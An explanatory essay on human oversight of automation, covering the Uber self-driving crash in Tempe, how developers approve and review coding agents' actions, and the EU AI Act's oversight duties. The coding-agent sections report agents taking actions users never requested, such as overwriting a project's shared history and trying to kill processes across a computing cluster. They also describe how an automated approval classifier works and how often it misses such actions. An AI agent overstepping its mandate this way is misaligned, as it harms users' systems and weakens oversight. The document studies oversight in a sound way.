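The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a typical goal for its class. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally continue along that lane. But whenever the classification changed, the software discarded Herzberg's earlier positions and, with no history, treated her as stationary. When a classification lasted long enough to build some history, the software predicted that she would travel along the lane she was in. It therefore never predicted that she would continue across the road.

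Classifying her correctly as a pedestrian would not have completely solved the problem, because the software did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians outside a crosswalk. It could have inferred from her movement that she was crossing, but only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian.

The software detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact, then did nothing for a second. Uber had built in this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car gave her no sound or light to signal that it had begun. If braking within the software's permitted limit could still prevent the collision after the delay, the car would brake. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gently, without braking hard to make the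 impact less severe. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The delay probably mattered less than it seems. Uber also limited how hard the software could brake (7 metres per second squared) and how quickly the braking could build up (5 metres per second squared per second). At that rate, the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum permitted braking, and only 1.2 seconds remained before impact. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if the car had begun braking immediately within these limits, it would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph. The software lost much more time in the preceding 4.4 seconds, when it tracked her without predicting that she would cross.

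The Volvo also had a factory system that could brake for pedestrians, but Uber's modifications turned it off whenever the self-driving software was in control. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's crossing. The factory system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British organisation, repeated the scenario on a closed course with a real car and a moving dummy. The car also avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

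### The operator's job

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The road straightened out 3.9 seconds before the impact, with Herzberg 243 feet ahead and nothing blocking the view. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice her and start braking. In video from the car, she seems to emerge from the darkness only two seconds before the impact, but investigators who visited the road at the same hour found that visibility was much better than in the video.

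Vasquez looked back at the road about one second before the impact. While the car was moving on public roads, she had spent 34 percent of the time looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She had looked there 23 times in the last three minutes. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road. She told investigators that her own phone was in her bag and that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet recorded no such activity. Her video account was streaming a television show throughout the drive.

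Uber tested its cars on fixed routes, and its fleet had driven this 11.2-mile loop about 50,000 times. Vasquez had completed it 73 times with the software in control. Operators could drive for up to ten hours and had to take a break after at most four and a half. Uber told them to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake.

Until autumn 2017, each car carried two people. One watched the road while the other recorded anything unusual on a laptop. Uber then replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to the driver, which allowed it to run more cars. Other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two operators (Fortune, 2019).

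A camera recorded each operator, but supervisors rarely checked the video unless someone had reported a problem. They still caught 18 operators breaking the rule against phones between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber retrained nine of them and dismissed the rest. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's videos before the crash. She had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

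### What laboratory work would predict

The laboratory research suggests that much of this design was harmful. Parasuraman and colleagues' participants missed most failures of a consistently reliable program, and an operator whose car has driven the same loop safely dozens of times has even less reason to expect one. Research on rare targets also suggests that operators would miss more failures. Uber's delay before braking was another problem, because it reduced false alarms but made the car react later to real hazards, and Uber relied on the operator to make up for it.

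The job's long shifts and tablet task explain less about this crash than one might expect. Vigilance declines over a long shift (the vigilance decrement), but Vasquez had been driving for only about 45 minutes that evening, and the NTSB found no evidence of fatigue. Camera footage shows her looking towards the console several times before the car reached a public road, so her attention had not simply worn out. The tablet gave her a competing task, but she had not touched it for 19 minutes before the crash.

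Laboratory work has less clear implications for removing the second operator. Searching in pairs did not reduce the prevalence effect in Wolfe's experiments. But a colleague in the next seat would presumably have noticed the operator watching a television show and objected, a benefit those experiments didn't test.

The experiments also explain little about why someone would watch television at work. Participants neglected the gauges because they had other assigned tasks, and they weren't given phones. The NTSB calls Vasquez's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". This goes somewhat beyond the evidence, since nobody knows whether she also watched videos when driving an ordinary car. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, attributes her behaviour to the 73 uneventful trips. The 18 other operators make it more plausible that the job encouraged phone use, but the NTSB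 doesn't report how many operators' videos Uber checked to find them.

### Assigning blame

The NTSB names as the probable cause Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It lists Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also blames Arizona's transport department for insufficient oversight of testing. Herzberg was crossing illegally and had taken methamphetamine, which may have impaired her judgment.

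Some people at Uber clearly knew before the crash that jaywalking pedestrians were a hazard, since the company's training included them and operators said they routinely encountered them. Yet the software assigned no goal to a person crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber's self-driving group had no safety division, and its head of operations also served as its safety manager despite lacking experience in safety management.

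Arizona required almost nothing of companies that tested self-driving cars with a person inside. An executive order issued 17 days before the crash made companies submit a written statement about safety if the car was empty, but not if it had an operator. Uber did not have to submit one because Vasquez was in the car, and the order did not require the company to explain how it would keep her attentive.

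Federal policy was also permissive. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration invited developers to submit safety assessments but did not require or evaluate them. Sixteen developers had submitted one by the time of the NTSB report, while 62 had permits to test in California alone. The NTSB recommended that the agency require and evaluate the assessments, including checking whether developers adequately monitored their operators.

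The criminal case concerned only Vasquez. The Yavapai County Attorney (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. Her office had taken the case because Maricopa County's prosecutors had previously worked with Uber, and it returned the case to them after clearing the company. Fortune (2019) reported that the county attorney wanted the police to investigate Vasquez further, and that Uber had settled with Herzberg's family.

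Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, according to Shepardson of Reuters. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, Newsday (2023) reported. ABC15 reported that her plea agreement would reduce the offence to a misdemeanour if she completed probation.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb blame in a similar way, but that this protects the technology at the operator's expense. People hold the nearest human responsible for a failure that person had only limited control over.

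One of her main examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot raised the nose until the wings stalled. When the nose was extremely high, the computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. If a pilot then correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. The two pilots' controls were not linked, so one could push forward while the other pulled back, without either knowing. American news coverage nevertheless focused on the pilots' failure to understand what was happening.

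Elish doesn't think every accident with a machine produces a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to its operators that it had not delivered the dose. The press blamed the computer. The operators could learn of the malfunction only from patients who felt pain, and investigators had spent months looking for the cause before the accidents became public.

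Elish wrote about the Tempe crash before the NTSB finished its investigation. She describes how websites and television repeatedly showed video of Vasquez, the operator, glancing down, and how coverage soon shifted to blaming Vasquez for the crash. Tempe's police chief said early on that Uber was probably not at fault and raised the possibility of seeking charges against Vasquez.

The idea fits Vasquez less well than it fits the Air France pilots. The pilots were trying to save the aircraft and received misleading signals, whereas she ignored a clear rule and a clear view of the road. She could have braked at any moment, and doing the job as Uber described it would probably have prevented the death. She had more than "limited" control over the car, and holding her responsible for the distraction is not a misattribution.

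But Uber made other decisions that contributed to the death and were outside Vasquez's control. It disabled the Volvo's automatic braking for pedestrians, wrote software that discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions, and chose to test with one operator. If people treat her distraction as the whole explanation, she is blamed for those decisions too. The NTSB avoided this by criticising Uber and Arizona at length. The criminal outcome fits Elish's idea better, since only Vasquez was convicted, though Elish writes about public perceptions of blame rather than legal liability. Prosecutors also have to prove a particular offence, so clearing Uber of a crime does not mean that it managed the risk well.

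Separating the operator's responsibility from Uber's is useful in practice because dismissing a distracted operator leaves her replacement to watch the same reliable car on the same loop. Uber had already dismissed nine operators for using their phones before Herzberg died.

### Two operators, a camera and a chime

Uber stopped its road tests after the crash and resumed them nine months later, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. It put two people back in each car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, and created a separate safety department. Its engineers changed the radar frequency and worked with Volvo on the brakes so that the factory system could stay on. They also removed the one-second delay, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash, and made the software keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed. Uber's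 own simulation suggested the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact and avoided Herzberg.

Uber also installed cameras that monitored where the operator in the driver's seat was looking. If the operator looked away from the road for several seconds, a chime sounded and the system sent a report to a supervisor, who reviewed the video.

The chime alone might not have saved Herzberg. Vasquez looked down about six seconds before the impact, and the NTSB estimated that the car needed to be braking fully about two seconds before impact to stop in time. A chime after three seconds would have left her about one second to look up, understand the situation and brake, and a chime after four would have left no time. The reports to supervisors were probably more valuable, because her 26.5-second glance on the previous lap would have triggered a report more than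 20 minutes before the crash. Operators who know that someone will see such a report also have a reason to leave their phones alone.

The NTSB said only that the cameras and the second operator began to address the problem. It did not report how often operators looked away before and after the change, so Uber's experience doesn't show how well the cameras worked. The cameras also measure where a person is looking, which is only part of attention. Someone whose mind has wandered can face the road and still fail to notice a pedestrian.

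When California began to allow tests of cars with no one inside in 2018, it required companies to monitor the vehicles remotely and continuously. A remote supervisor who has to notice the software's mistakes has much the same job as Vasquez had, but sees the road through a camera. Responding only to alerts would be easier. About 19 minutes before the crash, Vasquez received an alert that the software was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. But this arrangement works only if the software detects its own difficulties early enough, and in Tempe it detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact.

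## Coding agents: approving actions and reviewing finished work

An attentive operator in Tempe would have had only a few seconds to brake. Developers who supervise coding agents have more time to decide, but they still approve dangerous commands and accept faulty code.

### Prompts that are nearly always harmless

In manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file, which can mean dozens or hundreds of prompts a day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which users who have seen many harmless requests approve new ones without examining them. Users accepted 93 percent of prompts at the time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97 percent.

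A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness. If 97 requests in 100 are harmless, a careful person will approve all 97. People's efforts to avoid the prompts are stronger evidence. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules allowed almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off.

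For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48 percent said they read permission requests carefully, 34 percent said they skimmed them, and 21 percent said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Because these figures are self-reported, people probably review requests less carefully than they suggest. However, 77 percent said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

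Reading an approval prompt carefully doesn't always help, because the prompt may not show what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases, the actions went through on automatic approval. In 31, including some of the same cases, the prompt didn't give the user enough information. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever is in that script, and the prompt doesn't show the script.

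### One dangerous command per tester

Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a specially prepared environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about permission prompts. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which had no effect if approved, and recorded the tester's answer.

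Testers refused only 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. Anthropic's automated check, the core of its auto mode, blocked 937 of them, or 89 percent. The check blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed 6 that testers refused.

These totals imply that the check and the testers both caught 137 commands and both missed 110. As a second safeguard after the check, the testers would have caught 6 of the 116 commands it missed, or about 5 percent. That is lower than their overall rate, so the commands the check missed were apparently harder for people too. A human approver no more attentive than these testers would add very little to the automated check.

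Anthropic also reports that testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. That would be fine if Anthropic had chosen at random when the command appeared, but it doesn't say that it did. People who get through 50 prompts in a session may be those who click quickly.

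Fatigue during the session also can't explain why about 83 percent of testers approved the command near the beginning. They may have brought the habit of approving commands from their daily work, or they may not have understood this one. They may also have thought that nothing in a vendor's test environment was worth protecting, which would make approving a destructive command fairly reasonable. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 31 percent said they were more careful at work than on personal projects, so the stakes seem to matter. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual, and it is hard to say which effect was larger.

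The study also doesn't report how often testers refused harmless commands, and a tester who refused everything would have scored perfectly. Anthropic built the check and published the results to justify making it the default. The 89 percent may partly reflect a choice of commands that the check's rules cover well.

Its second piece of evidence comes from real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in each. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. The comparison would be misleading if the safety systems flag sessions in the two modes at different rates. Suppose each mode had 1,000 sessions, 6 of them harmful, and the safety systems flagged 95 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions,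 including all the harmful ones. The rates among flagged sessions would then be 6.3 and 2.4 percent, even though the two modes were equally safe.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026), an outside developer, readily believed that automated approval works better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but pointed out that 11 percent of the dangerous commands still got through. He also wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that auto mode resists attacks.

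### Independent experiments

Two independent experiments resemble the tester study, though neither repeats it. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the tool, and the file name looks ordinary. The request is unsafe only because the agent put the raw rows in the file several steps earlier.

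Twenty people used each of four versions of the approval screen.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
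| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last version shows, just above the decision buttons, that the attachment comes from raw invoice rows and that the agent's request would send it to the auditor. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. It is uncertain whether arranging that information helped further. After adjustment, the arrangement was associated with 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals, with a plausible range from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. The summary didn't help reviewers catch violations that depended on a chain of several steps, as they approved 7 of 30 with either the log or the summary.

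Even with the plainest prompt, people in this study refused 45 percent of unsafe requests, compared with 13.6 percent in Anthropic's study. The prevalence effect would predict a difference in this direction, since half the requests in this study were unsafe and judging them was the whole task. But the requests and the people also differed between the studies, so prevalence may explain only part of the difference.

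If one request in 1,000 were unsafe in ordinary work, a developer using the best screen at the same speed would spend more than nine hours on those 1,000 requests. At the rates in the table, the developer would refuse about 140 harmless requests and have a three-in-four chance of catching the unsafe one. Developers would presumably soon go back to approving nearly everything.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without a software background, who supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had requested. One group decided on each action individually and let through about 40 percent of the unrequested ones. A second group had a model review the actions, and about 46 percent went through. With about 40 people in each group, this doesn't show that people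 were better than the model, but the result is very different from Anthropic's 13.6 and 89 percent. Much of the difference may be because Yan's actions were harder to judge. An action nobody asked for can look harmless, whereas Anthropic's commands were clearly dangerous.

The third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. For each category they chose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. Setting rules in advance could reduce fatigue by letting people decide once, at leisure, but an "ask" rule still requires a decision each time. The agent took 148 unrequested actions, about 60 percent of the possible total, and people had approved 133 of these when prompted.

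This group saw about 11 prompts each, compared with 18 for the people who approved everything individually, but approved more of the unrequested actions. Seeing fewer prompts therefore did not make people more careful with each one. They may have felt they had already made the important decision when they set the rule, although Yan did not test this. Rules also took about as much time overall as individual approval, once Yan included the time spent setting them.

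### A program as the approver

Auto mode doesn't check read-only actions, such as opening a file, or edits inside the project folder, which the developer can undo. A classifier, which is a language model instructed to block certain kinds of action, checks everything else. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't use them to influence the classifier to make a bad decision.

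The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the action before deciding. Anthropic tested the stages on 10,000 real actions by its own employees' agents, and on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
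| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage cuts wrongly blocked actions from 850 in 10,000 to 40, which makes the check tolerable to work with, but it also lets more than twice as many overeager actions through. A program therefore faces the same trade-off as a person between interrupting work and missing overeager actions, and Anthropic chose fewer interruptions. The 17 percent figure is rough because it amounts to about nine actions.

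In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For instance, a user says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent overwrites the project's shared history. The request could cover that, but probably doesn't. A human approver who wrote the request knows what she meant, which gives her an advantage over the classifier if she reads the approval prompt.

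The check has prevented serious damage. In one long session at Anthropic, an agent tried to kill processes across about two thousand units of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors. The check flagged the commands before they ran.

After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Users see fewer prompts this way, and probably a larger share of them deserve attention, which should make a bad request easier to notice. But the agent has been working without prompts until then, so the user may not have been following closely and may have to reconstruct what it was doing. This is the closest that auto mode comes to the takeover problem in older automation, and Anthropic hasn't reported how well people decide in this situation.

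Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team plans on 14 August 2026. By 12 November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In an earlier post, it conceded that the automated check is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action.

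### Approving the plan

Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3 percent of its permission prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveys systems in which the user approves a plan instead of each step. A plan gives the user much more information to judge than the single line of code in a typical prompt. It also arrives once, before the agent has done anything, when changing course is easy.

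The 39 percent is good evidence that people read plans, but it isn't a detection rate, since a user may reject a sound plan because she prefers another approach. The vendor planted bad commands among good ones, but nobody did the same with plans, so we can't tell how many harmful plans people approved.

Plans also leave out decisions the agent makes along the way. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 employees of a large technology firm a web-browsing agent and let them review and edit its plan before it started. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the child price and estimated one. Half of these users noticed, and none of them got the right answer. Users could not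 have caught the problem by reviewing the original plan, because it arose only when the agent reached the website.

An operator who approves the work at a few points along the way might catch such decisions without facing hundreds of prompts again. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred confirming at intermediate points to confirming only at the end, but this preference doesn't show whether they caught more mistakes.

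### Code that passes its checks

Developers who let an agent work undisturbed have to judge the finished result. Some errors are obvious because the program crashes or a test fails. Others, called silent defects, pass the visible checks. The main study of how people deal with silent defects is *Looks Fine to Me*, in which 36 people who knew Python each completed six short tasks with a coding agent.

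The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks, had a silent defect in two, and had an error that made the supplied checks fail in the other two. These checks stood in for the tests that code must pass before a team adds it to a shared project. The researchers told participants that the checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, or question the agent. They could hand in the work only after the checks passed.

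One task was to calculate what members of a gym owed. The program had to add approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges, but the agent's version ignored refunds as well. If a member paid 50 and received a refund of 50, the correct balance was zero, but the program gave 50. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily expose this error, and neither would testing a cancelled charge, because the program handled those correctly. To find it, somebody had to test a refund or notice the mistake in the code.

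Participants resolved 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 percent. One of the 72 planned tasks had no usable result. The rate varied widely between tasks. Participants resolved 75 percent of the refund defects, but only 8 percent of those in a program that combined overlapping gym classes, where the agent's code also merged back-to-back classes. With a different choice of defects, the overall rate could easily have been 20 or 60 percent.

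Beginners resolved 17 percent, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the pattern is plausible because a reviewer has to understand the code well enough to guess where it might be wrong, and practice at delegating apparently doesn't teach that.

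### Where the checking went wrong

The researchers distinguish three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they have checked, which the study measured by asking them to rate their thoroughness and confidence. Behavioural oversight is observable checking, such as rereading the requirements or running a test. Effective oversight is finding and fixing the defect, which people can fail to do even when they have visibly checked the work and believe they checked it well.

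To find out where this happened, the researchers traced the checking in all 71 tasks.

| Stage | Tasks that reached it | Tasks lost since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| The agent delivered code with a silent defect | 71 | |
| The person did something beyond the required checks | 65 | 6 |
| They checked a risk specific to the task | 40 | 25 |
| The check produced evidence of the defect | 35 | 5 |
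| They recognised what the evidence meant | 30 | 5 |
| They fixed the defect | 26 | 4 |

Participants resolved two more defects without going through all these stages, for example by reading the code and correcting it directly.

Very few people skipped checking. The most common failure was making the checks too general. People ran the supplied example again, or asked the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for. Some also had the agent write the tests, which can work only if the person knows which requirements the tests cover. In one successful case, a participant noticed that none of the examples mixed uppercase and lowercase letters, tried one that did, and saw the program fail.

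In five tasks, people ran a test that exposed the defect but failed to notice it. A person can recognise that a balance of 50 after a full refund is wrong only if they have worked out that it should be zero. Someone who runs the program first and then asks whether the output looks reasonable can easily accept 50.

Between the two halves of the session, participants saw how their first three solutions had done. Their success with silent defects then rose from 28 to 51 percent. About 92 percent of tasks included extra checks in both halves, but in the second half more of the checks addressed a specific risk and more participants understood the results. The feedback may have caused the improvement, though practice would also help. One participant said that failing a task had made him suspect a trap in the questions, and developers at work seldom have such a good reason to expect one.

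### Why confidence and activity mislead

People rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 silent defects they missed. In the first half of the session, average confidence was 4.30 for the defects they resolved and 4.12 for those they missed. An employer who asked developers how sure they were would therefore learn almost nothing about whether they had missed a defect.

People's confidence seems to have come largely from evidence that couldn't support it. One participant said he had assumed the code was correct once his test cases and the supplied checks passed. Passing a check is evidence that code is correct only to the extent that faulty code would have failed it. The supplied checks could rule out obvious errors, but code with a silent defect passed them, as correct code did. Each participant received two correct solutions and two with silent defects, so half of the solutions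 that initially passed were wrong. Rerunning the same checks could not change those odds, but testing a refund could, because the correct and faulty programs would give different answers.

For the same reason, counting reviewers' actions is misleading. Ten runs of an uninformative test look more diligent in a log than a minute spent thinking about refunds. Reviewers spent 62 percent of their time not typing in tasks where they resolved the defect, compared with 43 percent in tasks where they missed it. They may have been reading the code or working out what could go wrong, but the logs can't show this. The researchers also recorded eye movements and heart rate, but neither reliably distinguished success from failure.

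Time spent was a better sign of whether people resolved the defect. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved it and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time went to correcting the defect and testing the new version after finding it, so the difference doesn't show that people who missed it would have found it with five more minutes.

Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were also somewhat informative, but only for comparing one person's reviews with each other, not for comparing reviewers. The sixteen participants who resolved one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the one they resolved. A team could ask developers which of the week's reviews they had done least carefully and have a colleague recheck those, though this would probably stop working if the answers affected pay.

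### After a visible failure

Several people interviewed before the experiment said an obvious failure had made them pay attention again. One said that discovering an AI system had cited a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it". If this effect lasts, an occasional obvious error might help people catch less obvious ones.

The experiment suggests that it fades quickly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects when the defective task came immediately after one with failed checks, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between, perhaps because one success was enough to restore their trust.

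The evidence for this is thin, and the researchers call the finding suggestive. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and the two groups mostly faced different tasks, even though results in this study depended enormously on the task. The contrast remained after the researchers adjusted for each task's difficulty, but such an adjustment is imprecise with so few cases. Overall, participants resolved about 39 percent of the silent defects that came before a visible failure and 40 percent of those that came after one.

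If this result holds up in a larger study, it would limit what teams can gain from planting errors in an agent's work to keep reviewers alert. Teams would have to plant errors very often, and each one takes time to find and remove.

### Clearer records of the agent's work

Agents usually produce a trace, a record of the steps they took and their reasons. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that the length of these records overwhelmed people, who missed small but important errors in them. In their second study, 12 people judged finished answers using three kinds of summary: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to the evidence, and a list of the agent's assumptions and the requirements that a correct answer had to meet.

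People correctly judged 39 percent of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52 percent with the linked text and 65 percent with the list of requirements. Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable, or that they would have done the same. But a sensible series of steps can still contain a misread number, which a summary of the steps does not show. People also found it hard to judge an answer when the summary included little about how the agent had reached it.

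The researchers then combined the list of requirements with the full trace, so that clicking a requirement led to the relevant passage and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged some answers with this design and others with the ordinary trace. Accuracy was 77.1 percent with the new design and 72.9 percent with the old one, a difference too small to mean much with 12 people. The new design may have saved time, since people took 230 seconds to correctly reject a wrong answer, compared with 271 seconds with the old one. But they were also more confident when they wrongly accepted an answer, rating their confidence at 4.8 out of 7 with the new design and 3.6 with the old.

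The approval screen that Hossain and colleagues designed seems to have had the opposite effect on confidence, which matched people's accuracy slightly better with the consequence summary than with the plain log. The difference was small and the studies used different tasks, but the designs could plausibly explain the contrast. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues put a green check mark beside each requirement that the agent's trace listed as met, even if it wasn't. Hossain and colleagues' screen described what was about to happen, and reviewers had to compare that with the user's limits themselves. A check mark encourages people to skip that comparison, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that their check marks contributed to the false confidence.

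Another program could read the long trace instead. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72 percent, the trace contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in most of those cases none of the agents acted on it. An independent program that read the trace might therefore catch many errors the agents overlooked. Wang and colleagues didn't build one, and they relied on a language model to decide what counted as evidence, so their findings are a reason to test the idea but don't show that it works.

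*Looks Fine to Me* suggests that tools should show which requirements nobody has tested. In the gym program, a note that no test included a refund would have addressed the stage where most participants went wrong. It would not have told them whether the code was right, so they would still have had to test a refund and know what balance to expect. The researchers have not tried this with users.

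## The EU AI Act's duty of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, will soon require human oversight of the AI systems it classes as high-risk. A person must monitor the system and be able to correct, override or stop it. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, education, policing and access to essential services, as well as safety components of products that other European laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

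### Who has to do what

The Act splits the work of human oversight between the provider, generally the organisation that develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. But an employer that creates an agent to sift CVs can become a provider itself, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026).

Article 14 concerns the provider. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, requires that the system reach the deployer in a form that enables the people overseeing it to do five things:

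1. understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies;
2. remain aware of automation bias;
3. interpret its output correctly;
4. decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
5. intervene, or halt it safely with a "stop" button or something similar.

The Act requires these abilities "as appropriate and proportionate", which is open to interpretation. The provider can build an oversight measure into the system or specify one for the deployer to carry out. For example, the provider could instruct deployers to allow fifteen minutes for each decision, but needing that much checking would make the system harder to sell.

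Article 26 of the AI Act requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell people when the system helps to make decisions about them. If the deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. The deployer can otherwise organise its staff as it likes.

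The Act sets a minimum number of overseers only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. National or EU lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

### Automation bias as a legal concept

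Automation bias means following a machine's output instead of checking the evidence oneself. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine what happens when a statute adopts this psychological concept, and describe the Act as dividing responsibility unevenly between providers and deployers. Article 14 requires providers to make it possible for overseers to be aware of the bias, while Article 26, which sets out deployers' duties, doesn't mention it. But deployers set the workload and targets, which probably affect how often overseers check the output.

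Awareness is also a modest requirement. A provider could argue that a warning on the screen is enough, and a regulator would struggle to prove that an overseer was unaware of the bias when she approved a mistake. Awareness doesn't necessarily change what people do, either. In Bahner's experiment with the life-support system, people who had only heard that the program could be wrong checked less than those who had seen it go wrong.

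*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes a study in which 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses rated their concern about patients in ten historical intensive-care cases. When the AI's predictions were most accurate, participants did 53 to 67 percent better than without AI. When the predictions were most misleading, they did 96 to 120 percent worse, including on cases that nurses without AI handled easily. Notes pointing to the relevant data did not significantly change the effect of the predictions.

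These figures describe the extremes, and nearly all the participants were students. But Morey and colleagues' follow-up analysis suggests that participants did not reliably recognise when the AI was wrong, and that they weren't being lazy or knowingly leaving the decision to it. A reminder about automation bias helps people who have stopped checking, but it may do little if they check and see what the AI has led them to expect.

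### New dates and unfinished standards

The oversight duties were originally set to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by purpose, such as those used in hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment took effect on 27 July. Legislators postponed the duties mainly because technical standards were late and countries had not set up the authorities to enforce the rules.

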